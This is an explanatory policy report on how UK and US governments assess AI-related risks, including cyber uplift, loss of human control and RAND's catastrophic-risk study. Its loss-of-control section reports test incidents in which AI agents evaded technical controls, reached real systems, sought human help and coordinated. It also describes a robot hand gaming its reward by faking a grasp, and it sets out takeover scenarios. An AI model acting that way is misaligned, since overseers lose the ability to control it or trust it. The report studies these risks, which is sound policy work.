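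### What a risk owner has to work out

AI could change attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability by different amounts. For cyber attacks, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

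So the owner of a cyber entry would mostly raise the estimate of capability. The estimate of vulnerability may have to go up too, because every AI system that a water company connects to its control equipment gives attackers another way in. The owner also has to consider impact, since attackers who can search stolen data faster could do more harm with it.

The owner then turns all of this into one percentage. In its 2026 guide, the UK government requires owners to provide evidence about AI but doesn't explain how to convert it into a score. Readers therefore can't tell how much AI affected a published score, if at all.

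### The 2023 assessment of generative AI

The government had already described AI as an amplifier in 2023, in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Generative AI creates new content, such as text or images. Officials drew on research, intelligence assessments, expert views and open sources. Many of their judgements use the standard phrases of British intelligence analysis, in which "highly likely" means 80–90%, "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%.

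Their central judgement was that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones by 2025, although it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They described three overlapping groups of risks:

- Digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, were the most likely and would have the highest impact.
- Risks to politics and society, such as deepfakes and personalised disinformation, would grow until they were as significant as the digital ones.
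- Physical risks would probably rise as organisations built AI into infrastructure.

Officials also thought generative AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025, and that open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones. They predicted that terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would almost certainly still struggle to get the materials.

The assessment left out military uses of AI. It covered only "key risks" and stopped at 2025, because progress was fast and nobody agreed on how to measure what models could do. It didn't score risks the way the register does, so a risk owner could use it to decide whether to raise or lower a score, but not by how much.

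### Cyber attack

The 2026 register has three new entries for cyber attacks, and Infosecurity Magazine summarises their scenarios:

- In the data entry, attackers break into one or more colocation data centres, which house the computers of many organisations, and steal customer records, intellectual property or operational details. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, but restoring the information could take years.
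- In the water entry, destructive malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems. Recovery could take several months.
- In the policing entry, an attack compromises investigations, puts staff at risk and cuts officers off from intelligence. The worst effects last several days, and disruption could continue for months.

Skilled people could carry out any of these attacks without AI. AI matters because it could let more groups attempt them, or let the same groups attempt them more often.

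In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over the next two years. Its scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, their suppliers and organised crime | Less skilled attackers |
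|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | moderate uplift | moderate uplift | uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | uplift | uplift | significant uplift |
| Malware and other tools | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal uplift | moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network | minimal uplift | minimal uplift | no uplift |
| Taking data out | uplift | uplift | uplift |

A risk owner can match the attacker and stages in this table to a scenario, which makes it much easier to use than a general warning. The water attack, for instance, depends heavily on malware and on moving through a network, and the NCSC expected AI to help relatively little with either. But the agency assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and it advised keeping that assumption under review.

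By May 2025 the NCSC was more worried about software flaws. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it expected the most significant development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit these flaws. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't improve, but thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by then.

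The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review, the agency judged that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

That judgement means 80–90%, and it covers any such ransomware attack, including one that a company contains quickly. The register's 5–25% covers only a severe attack. Lesser incidents are common. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. POST, Parliament's science and technology office,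 notes that the NCSC classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant" in its 2025 review. A risk owner would need to know what share of incidents become as severe as the register's scenarios and whether AI is changing that share, but neither the NCSC's estimate nor the register's shows this.

The evidence has changed quickly since the government published the register in July. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Then two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency itself wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that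 progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If so, the owners of the register's cyber entries should probably reassess them.

They would also have to judge how much AI helps defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. In its November review, the agency wrote that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own systems, but only with investment and disciplined adoption. Both could be true if attackers benefit first, but the cyber entries look only two years ahead.

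A cyber attack can also cause a disaster that the register lists separately. The Record noted that an earlier edition rated cyber attacks on infrastructure "moderate" as a group but a total failure of the electricity transmission system "catastrophic", even though an attack could cause that failure. The 2026 edition has the same split for water. If the owner of the cyber risk considers AI only in the moderate scenario, and the owner of the catastrophic risk considers only accidents, neither will count AI's effect on the worst case.

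### Chemical and biological attack

The UK government wrote in its 2023 assessment that violent non-state groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. AI companies were building safeguards, but these varied in effectiveness. Attackers would still need components, manufacturing equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The government added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed up their decline.

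On this reasoning, AI mainly improves an attacker's knowledge, which is only one part of their capability. The owner of a CBRN entry should therefore raise the likelihood by less than a model's biology exam score might suggest. The increase could still be large for an attacker who already has a laboratory and materials but doesn't know how to use them.

The register has separate CBRN entries for smaller, medium and larger attacks, which complicates the scoring. If AI helped a group carry out a large release instead of a small one, the number of attacks would stay the same, but the owner would have to raise the likelihood of the larger scenario and perhaps lower that of the smaller one. The owner also lacks the steady flow of incidents that can be used to check estimates for cyber attacks. The government says that further evidence strengthened several of its terrorist and state threat assessments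 in 2026, but it does not say whether any of that evidence was about AI.

An engineered disease is especially hard to classify, because its release would be an attack but its effects could resemble a natural pandemic. The register's pandemic entry covers only non-malicious events. None of the 22 risks in the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) health register is a deliberate release, and the agency considered its method inappropriate for an entirely hypothetical pathogen. It does expect such a pathogen to behave much like one of its existing scenarios. Hospitals could therefore use plans they already have, but those plans don't help estimate how much AI has raised the chance of needing them.

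### Elections and public information

The new entry on interference in democracy includes attacks on election infrastructure, harassment, a worsening online information space, hacking a party or prominent person and leaking the material, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could contribute to most of them, for example by faking a recording of a candidate or speeding up a break-in to a party's email. In 2023 officials noted that generative AI tools had already proved able to persuade people on political issues.

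The available figures on disinformation mostly measure exposure and expert concern. The House of Lords Library cites a survey in which 56% of social media users, and 65% of those aged 16 to 34, had come across false or misleading news. It also notes that the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation second among global risks for the next two years. These figures don't show how much of the false content came from AI or whether it changed anyone's vote. The owner of the disinformation entry can't use the NCSC's estimates from May 2025 to fill this gap, because the agency excluded influence operations.

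Scoring is also difficult because some harms, such as a leak of party emails, happen on a particular date, while others, such as worsening online debate, develop gradually. The government lists disinformation as a separate chronic risk, so AI often affects this entry in two steps. It makes disinformation more convincing or cheaper to produce, and the disinformation then makes an election easier to disrupt. The risk's owner needs evidence for both steps.

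The week before the register came out, ministers announced tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations, according to Defence Online. These measures could reduce foreign interference whatever technology is involved, but they would do little about deepfakes.

### How the 2023 judgements held up

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
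| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | The NCSC found no novel weaknesses behind the autumn's AI-assisted attacks | right for cyber attacks |
| Some threats grow sharply in speed and scale | AI-assisted attacks rose markedly from September 2026 | right direction, possibly too early |
| Full automation of hacking is unlikely | Two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test in late 2026 | poor guide to the period after 2025 |
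| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | A new register entry, but no common measure | unclear |
| Physical supplies still limit terrorists | The later NCSC assessments cover only cyber threats | untested there |
| Unanticipated risks emerge | AI models reached real systems during security tests | right, but hard to get wrong |

Events so far have supported the judgement that AI amplifies existing risks, though an amplified risk can still be very large. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he said was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale.

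The predicted timing was less accurate. Martin reported that as late as September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. The prediction about open-source models may also have reassured people too much. Attackers didn't need open models that outperformed the best commercial ones, because cheap and capable models were enough for the attacks the NCSC described in November.

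### What ten unchanged scores can hide

Suppose a register has ten scenarios, each with a 1.5% likelihood over the same period, and AI triples each likelihood to 4.5%. All ten scenarios stay in the 1–5% band, so nothing on the matrix moves. If the scenarios are independent, meaning that one happening makes none of the others more or less likely, the chance that at least one happens is:

- before AI: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%
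- after AI: 1 − 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 37%

The chance of two or more, which might compete for the same specialists, rises even faster, from about 0.9% to 7%.

The ten scenarios are probably not independent, since a single new hacking tool could help attackers in several sectors at once. In the extreme case, if all ten happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one rises only from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the country would face all ten emergencies at once.

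For a case in between, suppose there is a 10% chance that a powerful tool spreads among attackers. If it does, each scenario has a 27% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. The average is still 4.5%, so the scores don't change. Compared with the independent case, the chance of at least one emergency falls from 37% to 26%, while the chance of three or more rises from about 1% to 5%.

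The expected number of emergencies triples in all three cases, from 0.15 to 0.45. Officials could detect this if every owner reported percentages with and without AI and a central team combined them. They may already do so in the classified assessment, but readers of the public matrix would see no change.

### Where the approach works and where it fails

The amplifier approach avoids double counting and uses risk owners' existing knowledge and plans. The government has not needed a separate AI entry to start using AI for cyber defence. It has tested frontier AI on its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues", according to Martin. It has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

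The main gap is that a harm outside the existing list has no owner to report it. In 2023 officials warned that one large organisation's careless use of AI could cause cascading failures, and that critical services could come to depend on opaque supply chains controlled by a few firms. The digital resilience entry may partly cover these risks.

The incidents of summer 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, are harder to place in the register. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The register's cyber entries assume an attacker with intent, but an AI system can do harm that no human intended, so a risk owner following the usual method would have no attacker's intent to assess. The government could have one team collect AI harms that no risk owner has claimed and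 propose new entries for the serious ones.

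## Do governments assess the loss of human control over AI?

The UK government assesses loss of control over AI in words, without giving a probability in any of its main public judgements. The National Risk Register (NRR) has no scenario for it. Ministers' warnings became much stronger after the summer of 2026, when AI agents went beyond what their operators intended in several tests. The government is now working out how it would respond to a serious incident of this kind.

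### What officials mean by loss of control

In October 2026 the government described loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is narrower than the account in the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries, including the UK, commissioned. The House of Lords Library explains that the 2025 edition of that report describes two routes:

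- **Active loss of control:** an AI system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to be hard to control or because its behaviour conflicts with what people intended.
- **Passive loss of control:** people stop overseeing AI properly. Its decisions may be too fast or opaque to check, people may trust it too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

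The Cabinet Office's wording covers active loss of control but probably not passive loss. If every bank let AI models make lending decisions that nobody could check, people would have lost control of lending even though no model had evaded human control. The distinction matters for a risk register because an active loss could begin on a particular day, like other acute risks, while a passive loss would develop over years.

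The phrase "loss of control" also covers events of very different severity, from contained incidents, in which people notice what the system is doing, stop it and repair the damage, to cases where they never regain control. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, in a passage that a peer read out in a House of Lords debate, according to Westminster Brief.

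Many possible incidents would fall in between. For example, an AI system might spread through several companies' computers and take weeks to remove. Emergency planners can probably help most in these cases. After an irreversible loss of control, there might be no recovery to plan for, so almost all the useful work would be prevention.

RAND recommended in 2025 that governments and AI developers agree on a clear definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. According to the House of Lords Library, the UK government had commissioned the research. The Cabinet Office's phrase is a start on the definition, but it doesn't specify when a misbehaving agent becomes a national emergency.

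### What officials judged from 2023 to early 2026

*Future risks of frontier AI*, an October 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science, covers loss of control. Citing the paper, the House of Lords Library reports that it is uncertain how quickly AI could gain the abilities needed to undermine human control, and whether AI systems would use them. The harm would depend on the system's objectives and what it had the power to do. Some experts thought loss of control could threaten human existence if the system controlled weapons or financial systems.

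In November 2023 the UK and the other countries at the Bletchley Park summit declared that "substantial risks" might come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and that these risks were hard to predict. Officials were therefore fairly confident that the problem deserved study, but they did not estimate how likely it was.

By December 2025 AISI had test results to draw on, and it reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The tests did not establish whether models would use these capabilities outside a laboratory. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. By then MI5 had also raised loss of control as a potential future threat.

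In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior UK minister, told an MP that loss of control was "taken seriously by many experts" and warranted close attention, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not say how likely the government itself thought this was.

Narayan gave a similar answer in March 2026 when asked which mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. The reply, also on Parallel Parliament, described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals, but named no coordinating mechanism. The fund had grown from £15 million in December.

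### The summer 2026 incidents as evidence

The tone changed after several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026. The House of Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Narayan, who was by then AI minister and attended Cabinet, made a statement to Parliament three days later.

Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents in which operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. Some agents got around technical controls or reached real systems they were not supposed to. Others tried to get real people to do things for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days.

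All of this happened in testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Narayan also said that some test environments had faulty settings, that some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to operate as if they were in one after reaching the real internet.

The AI Security Institute's incident is the most useful one for a risk assessor because the institute published how often the behaviour occurred. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

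An assessor couldn't use that 8% as a likelihood score. It comes from a single task, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, and it measures how often agents misbehaved, not how often people lost control of them. But it suggests that the behaviour was not a fluke under those conditions. The one-hour figure counts only the time after discovery, and an agent that hides its activity well could be active for much longer before anyone notices.

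The government's firmest judgement, given by Narayan, was that existing security practices for AI agents, together with comprehensive monitoring, would have "almost certainly" prevented the incidents. That is plausible, given how permissive the tests were, but the practices only help if organisations follow them, and even AISI, the government's own specialist in testing these models, had an incident. Narayan also acknowledged that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards.

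The statement is much less definite about the future. Narayan warned of a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, but gave Parliament no estimate of how likely that was. Narayan also did not call the summer incidents a "loss of control", which seems right for most purposes because the operators regained control. The incidents were probably closest to what Apollo Research calls deviation, the mildest of its three categories.

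### Preparing for an incident involving AI agents

The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan didn't say how the money would be divided, so the response programme could receive much less than the full amount.

On 12 October the government added that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI were looking at how responders should deal with such incidents. It judged that a major one could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise. This is the closest officials have come to a public judgement about impact, but it does not estimate deaths or costs.

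The government also plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. These reports would help risk assessors as well as responders. Severe incidents are too rare to estimate rates from, but assessors could use several years of near-miss reports to estimate how often agents exceed their limits, how long people take to notice and which safeguards usually stop the agents. So far, ministers have committed only to exploring the idea, and they want to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to do the reporting.

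The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher cyber security rules for essential services, including health, energy and water, and for data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. It would also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. In October the government said it would explore strengthening parts of the Bill and the wider regime against AI risks, including loss of control. The summer incidents started with AI developers and AISI, so a duty that applied only to hospitals and utilities might produce a report only after an agent had reached one of them. A duty to report "attacks" might also miss damage that an AI system does without anyone intending it.

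Some of the other measures need no new law. The NCSC published advice on deploying AI agents securely in August. AISI is restricting internet access in its tests and monitoring the tests in real time. Ministers are also considering adding protections for autonomous AI to the Cyber Assessment Framework, part of the UK's existing cyber security rules, or to a forthcoming statutory code of practice.

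### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The strongest warning so far from a UK government body is in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November and written by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Burnham asked them to publish the letter and read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

The directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them if development continued on its current course. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

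Their reasoning partly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models. The directors wrote that the fully automated version "has come a lot closer in recent months". If it happened, people would have less time to test each model before the next one existed, and might not understand how the new model worked.

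They also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is good evidence of growing capability but only indirect evidence about control, which also depends on how models behave and how well people supervise them.

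The letter gives no probability for its main judgement. Its wording, "could", is compatible with a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and the directors stressed their own uncertainty. Burnham went further in public and said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

Burnham also linked the warning to a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which seems to have involved AI tools. The prime minister told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are serious, but they are evidence that people are misusing AI, and a risk assessor should count them separately from cases in which AI systems act outside human control.

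Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair. The government also wants international agreement on four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is a better working definition of control than October's because it also covers passive loss of control. The others include openness about risks and incidents, and independent checks on developers.

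### Has loss of control entered the register?

As of December 2026, the UK's National Risk Register had no loss-of-control scenario. In February, an MP asked whether the next edition would include one. The Cabinet Office replied that it kept all risks under review but did not commit to adding one, according to Parallel Parliament. That edition came out in July without one, about two weeks before the AI Security Institute discovered its own incident.

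The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is harder to judge because it is classified and officials can update it at any time, so they may have added a loss-of-control scenario since the summer. But Narayan's long list of measures in September didn't include one, and the government hasn't announced one since. The scenarios in the science department's AI risk register are the only ones ministers have publicly confirmed, and outsiders can't see their likelihood scores, if they have any.

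Few other governments have clearly done more. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists AI escaping human control among possible future risks. RAND's study of global catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security considers whether AI could disempower humans.

Individual officials are sometimes more willing than governments to give numbers. In a US survey, dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. These are personal opinions, and no government has adopted them as its own assessment.

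### Is the evidence good enough for a formal scenario?

The NSRA's earlier entry rule set a very low bar, requiring evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. Even if his estimate were 1,000 times too high and the remaining risk were spread evenly over 50 years, the yearly chance would still be 1 in 100,000. That figure is for human extinction, but a scenario with a few thousand deaths would be more than severe enough for the register.

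One expert's belief only weakly meets the rule's requirement for evidence, but the lack of a precedent doesn't have to rule out an estimate. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The government's own statements also support the case for a scenario. In October it said that incidents with AI agents would require new expertise and capabilities, which should meet its test of needing different planning. A scenario would also help the staff of the new response programme, who need a rough idea of how many organisations an incident might affect, and for how long, before they can decide how many people to train.

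Sceptics can point out that every incident so far happened in a test and that people contained it. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks, and how they interact, rather than simply adding a new category of risk. On that view, officials might learn more by improving the entries they already have.

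The bigger problem is that any score would depend heavily on guesses. Suppose an emergency requires three things within five years: an AI system escapes its limits outside a test, people fail to contain it quickly, and it then does severe harm. Here are two sets of made-up but defensible estimates:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes outside a test | 50% | 90% |
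| People fail to contain it quickly | 2% | 20% |
| It does severe harm | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9% |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |

The summer incidents provide some evidence about the first step, very little about the second and almost none about the third. The five-year horizon for accidents adds to the difficulty, because nobody has tested the safeguards for the systems that could exist by then. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five.

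Better evidence also depends on access to the newest models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share them. If a company stopped cooperating, an official score could become out of date as the technology advanced.

These objections apply more strongly to a precise score than to a written scenario. Officials already leave some entries off the matrix and give others very wide ranges, as they did with the digital resilience failure. They could do the same for a loss of control that people eventually contain, such as an AI system that disrupts several essential services for two weeks before engineers remove it. An irreversible loss fits the register less well, so the government could assess it separately, along with the question of which AI systems companies should be allowed to build.

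## What did the US assessment of global catastrophic risks find about AI?

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the risks that could threaten civilisation worldwide. RAND researchers carried it out for the government, and in 2024 they compared AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroid strikes. They concluded that AI mainly makes other catastrophes more likely or more harmful, and they declined to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe was. They also found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humans within 30 years. The team ran its literature search in September 2023, so these findings are now dated.

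### What Congress ordered

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. Most of its text is in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction.

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment and involve senior officials from across the government, including the State, Defense and Energy departments, the FBI and NASA. The original bill would have made the president responsible, with support from a committee. The final Act assigned the job to lower-ranking officials and gave the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessment.

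The Secretary had one year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years. Each report has to include:

- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where these are feasible and credible
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
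- proposals for assessing these risks better.

The Act's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental or intentional threats from "emerging technologies". It doesn't mention AI by name, but the RAND team took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. The team covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

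### How RAND compared the six risks

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The department published the study as its first assessment under the Act, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), but the findings don't necessarily reflect its official view. The study came out about ten months after the deadline, judging by the 31 October date of RAND's newsletter announcing it, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

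The team reviewed unclassified research and assessed, for each risk, what could cause it, what harm it could do, how good the evidence was, and what people could do about it. The harms they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people could still count as a catastrophe if it stopped society from functioning.

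The scale is very different from the UK's. RAND's lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer". The UK's pandemic scenario is far above the threshold for the UK's top band, but it would fall into RAND's lowest band if nobody died outside the UK.

There is no combined score and no ranking. The table below gives the main judgements.

| Risk | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
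| AI | deeply uncertain, no estimate | increasing, but by an unknown amount | few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | once in about 10 million years | constant or decreasing | geological record and observations of space |
| Supervolcano | once in about 15,000 years | constant | clear for past eruptions, weaker for global effects |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | increasing | good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
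| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | increasing | good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points |
| Severe pandemic | human behaviour is raising it | increasing | strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |

Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the two natural rates amount to roughly a 0.2% chance of a super-eruption and a 0.0003% chance of a 3 km asteroid impact.

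The AI trend is less clear than the table suggests. Willis and colleagues list the risk as increasing in one table, but elsewhere they write that the uncertainties make any change hard to determine with confidence. They seem to have expected the risk to rise as AI became more capable and more widely used, but couldn't tell by how much. They thought much would depend on how seriously society took safety, testing and regulation. One encouraging sign they cited was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required some AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

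### Why an asteroid is easier to assess than AI

Astronomers can count asteroids, track their orbits and calculate which ones might hit Earth. Craters record past impacts, and physicists can use an object's size and speed to estimate the blast. Human activity doesn't change an asteroid's course unless people try to deflect it.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't measure how often one occurs. The risk depends on what companies build, what governments allow and where people use AI, all of which can change within months. Researchers also disagree about how a more capable system would lead to a catastrophe, so they have no agreed model that better data could improve.

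Willis and colleagues describe this as "deep uncertainty", meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces are related, which probabilities to use or how to value the possible outcomes. Analysts often ask experts for estimates when data are missing, but the team thought this would probably be inadequate for risks this new. They mentioned surveys of AI researchers, including one with a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, and treated the results as opinions that showed the need for more research.

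The risk from AI is also hard to estimate because AI amplifies other risks, and the size of those risks is itself uncertain. Suppose AI makes nuclear war this century one-tenth more likely. That adds 0.1 percentage points if the original chance is 1%, but 8 points if it is 80%. Even a researcher who knew exactly how AI affected nuclear decisions could not estimate the extra risk well without a good estimate of the original chance.

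### How AI could make other catastrophes worse

Willis and colleagues thought AI differed from the other five risks because it has no physical effect of its own. They compared it to petrol on a fire. They thought it could do harm either because people deliberately use it to try to cause a catastrophe or because it influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

The second route doesn't require a very advanced system. One cause is a badly specified goal. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. Another cause is that a system trained in one setting can fail in a different one. Attackers can also corrupt training data or alter what a system sees, as researchers did when they put stickers on a stop sign and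 a vehicle's vision system no longer recognised it.

**Nuclear war.** The team thought the least likely case was a poorly designed AI system setting off a weapon by itself. It thought AI was much more likely to give leaders a false warning of an attack, leading them to retaliate. A government might also start a war deliberately because it overestimated how well AI and sensors could find all of its enemy's weapons. Even AI unconnected to nuclear weapons could make rivals trust each other less, for example by improving military deception.

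AI could increase the risk of a pandemic by helping someone design a dangerous pathogen. The assessment's best-documented example involved chemical weapons, not pathogens. Researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity and used it to generate candidate weapons. But an attacker would still have to make the substance, a barrier UK officials also pointed to in 2023.

**Climate and ecosystems.** AI uses a lot of energy, and a system that maximised farm output could speed up deforestation if nobody had told it to value forests. The team thought people were about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe by using AI as they were without it, and said the likelihood without it "seems high as it is".

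**Infrastructure and finance.** In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of faulty software. AI could cause larger failures of this kind in markets, power grids or water systems. Willis and colleagues argued that whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend mainly on how fragile and connected the systems were, and less on how advanced the AI was.

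The researchers also expected AI to reduce some risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development or improving asteroid detection. Overall, they found inadequate evidence that AI's effects would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years.

The description of AI as an amplifier of other risks has lasted fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, still describes AI as worsening cyber attacks, the manipulation of information and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

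### What the study concluded about AI taking control

Willis and colleagues also considered "global human disempowerment", a severe form of loss of control. In this scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people, either by design or by improving itself. It then pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and people can no longer understand or resist what it does.

The team thought the likelihood of an AI catastrophe over a century was unknowable. They found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen in the next 30 years. They thought it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people lost control of a very capable system, and described such scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis.

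This is the weakest part of the study. A lack of compelling evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, especially when the same team considered the future of AI deeply uncertain. The footnote for the 30-year judgement cites only two works, one about AI consciousness and one about whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. A system could escape human control without being conscious, and it could become very capable through gradual progress, so neither work does much to support a judgement that reaches into the 2050s.

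The chapter also partly answers the question it raises about how a catastrophe would follow. If a malicious person could use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, an AI system with harmful goals might try the same things. It would face the same physical obstacles as the person, which is a good reason to doubt that it would succeed easily but not a reason to leave the scenario out.

The summer 2026 incidents made the early steps of the scenario hard to dismiss as hypothetical, but they are much weaker evidence about global disempowerment.

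### Was the team right to avoid probabilities?

Congress asked for estimates of the combined risk over 30 years, but the study's overall findings include none. The Act allows exceptions for individual threats where estimates aren't feasible or credible, but not for the total. A critic could reasonably say that the team left out the number Congress most wanted.

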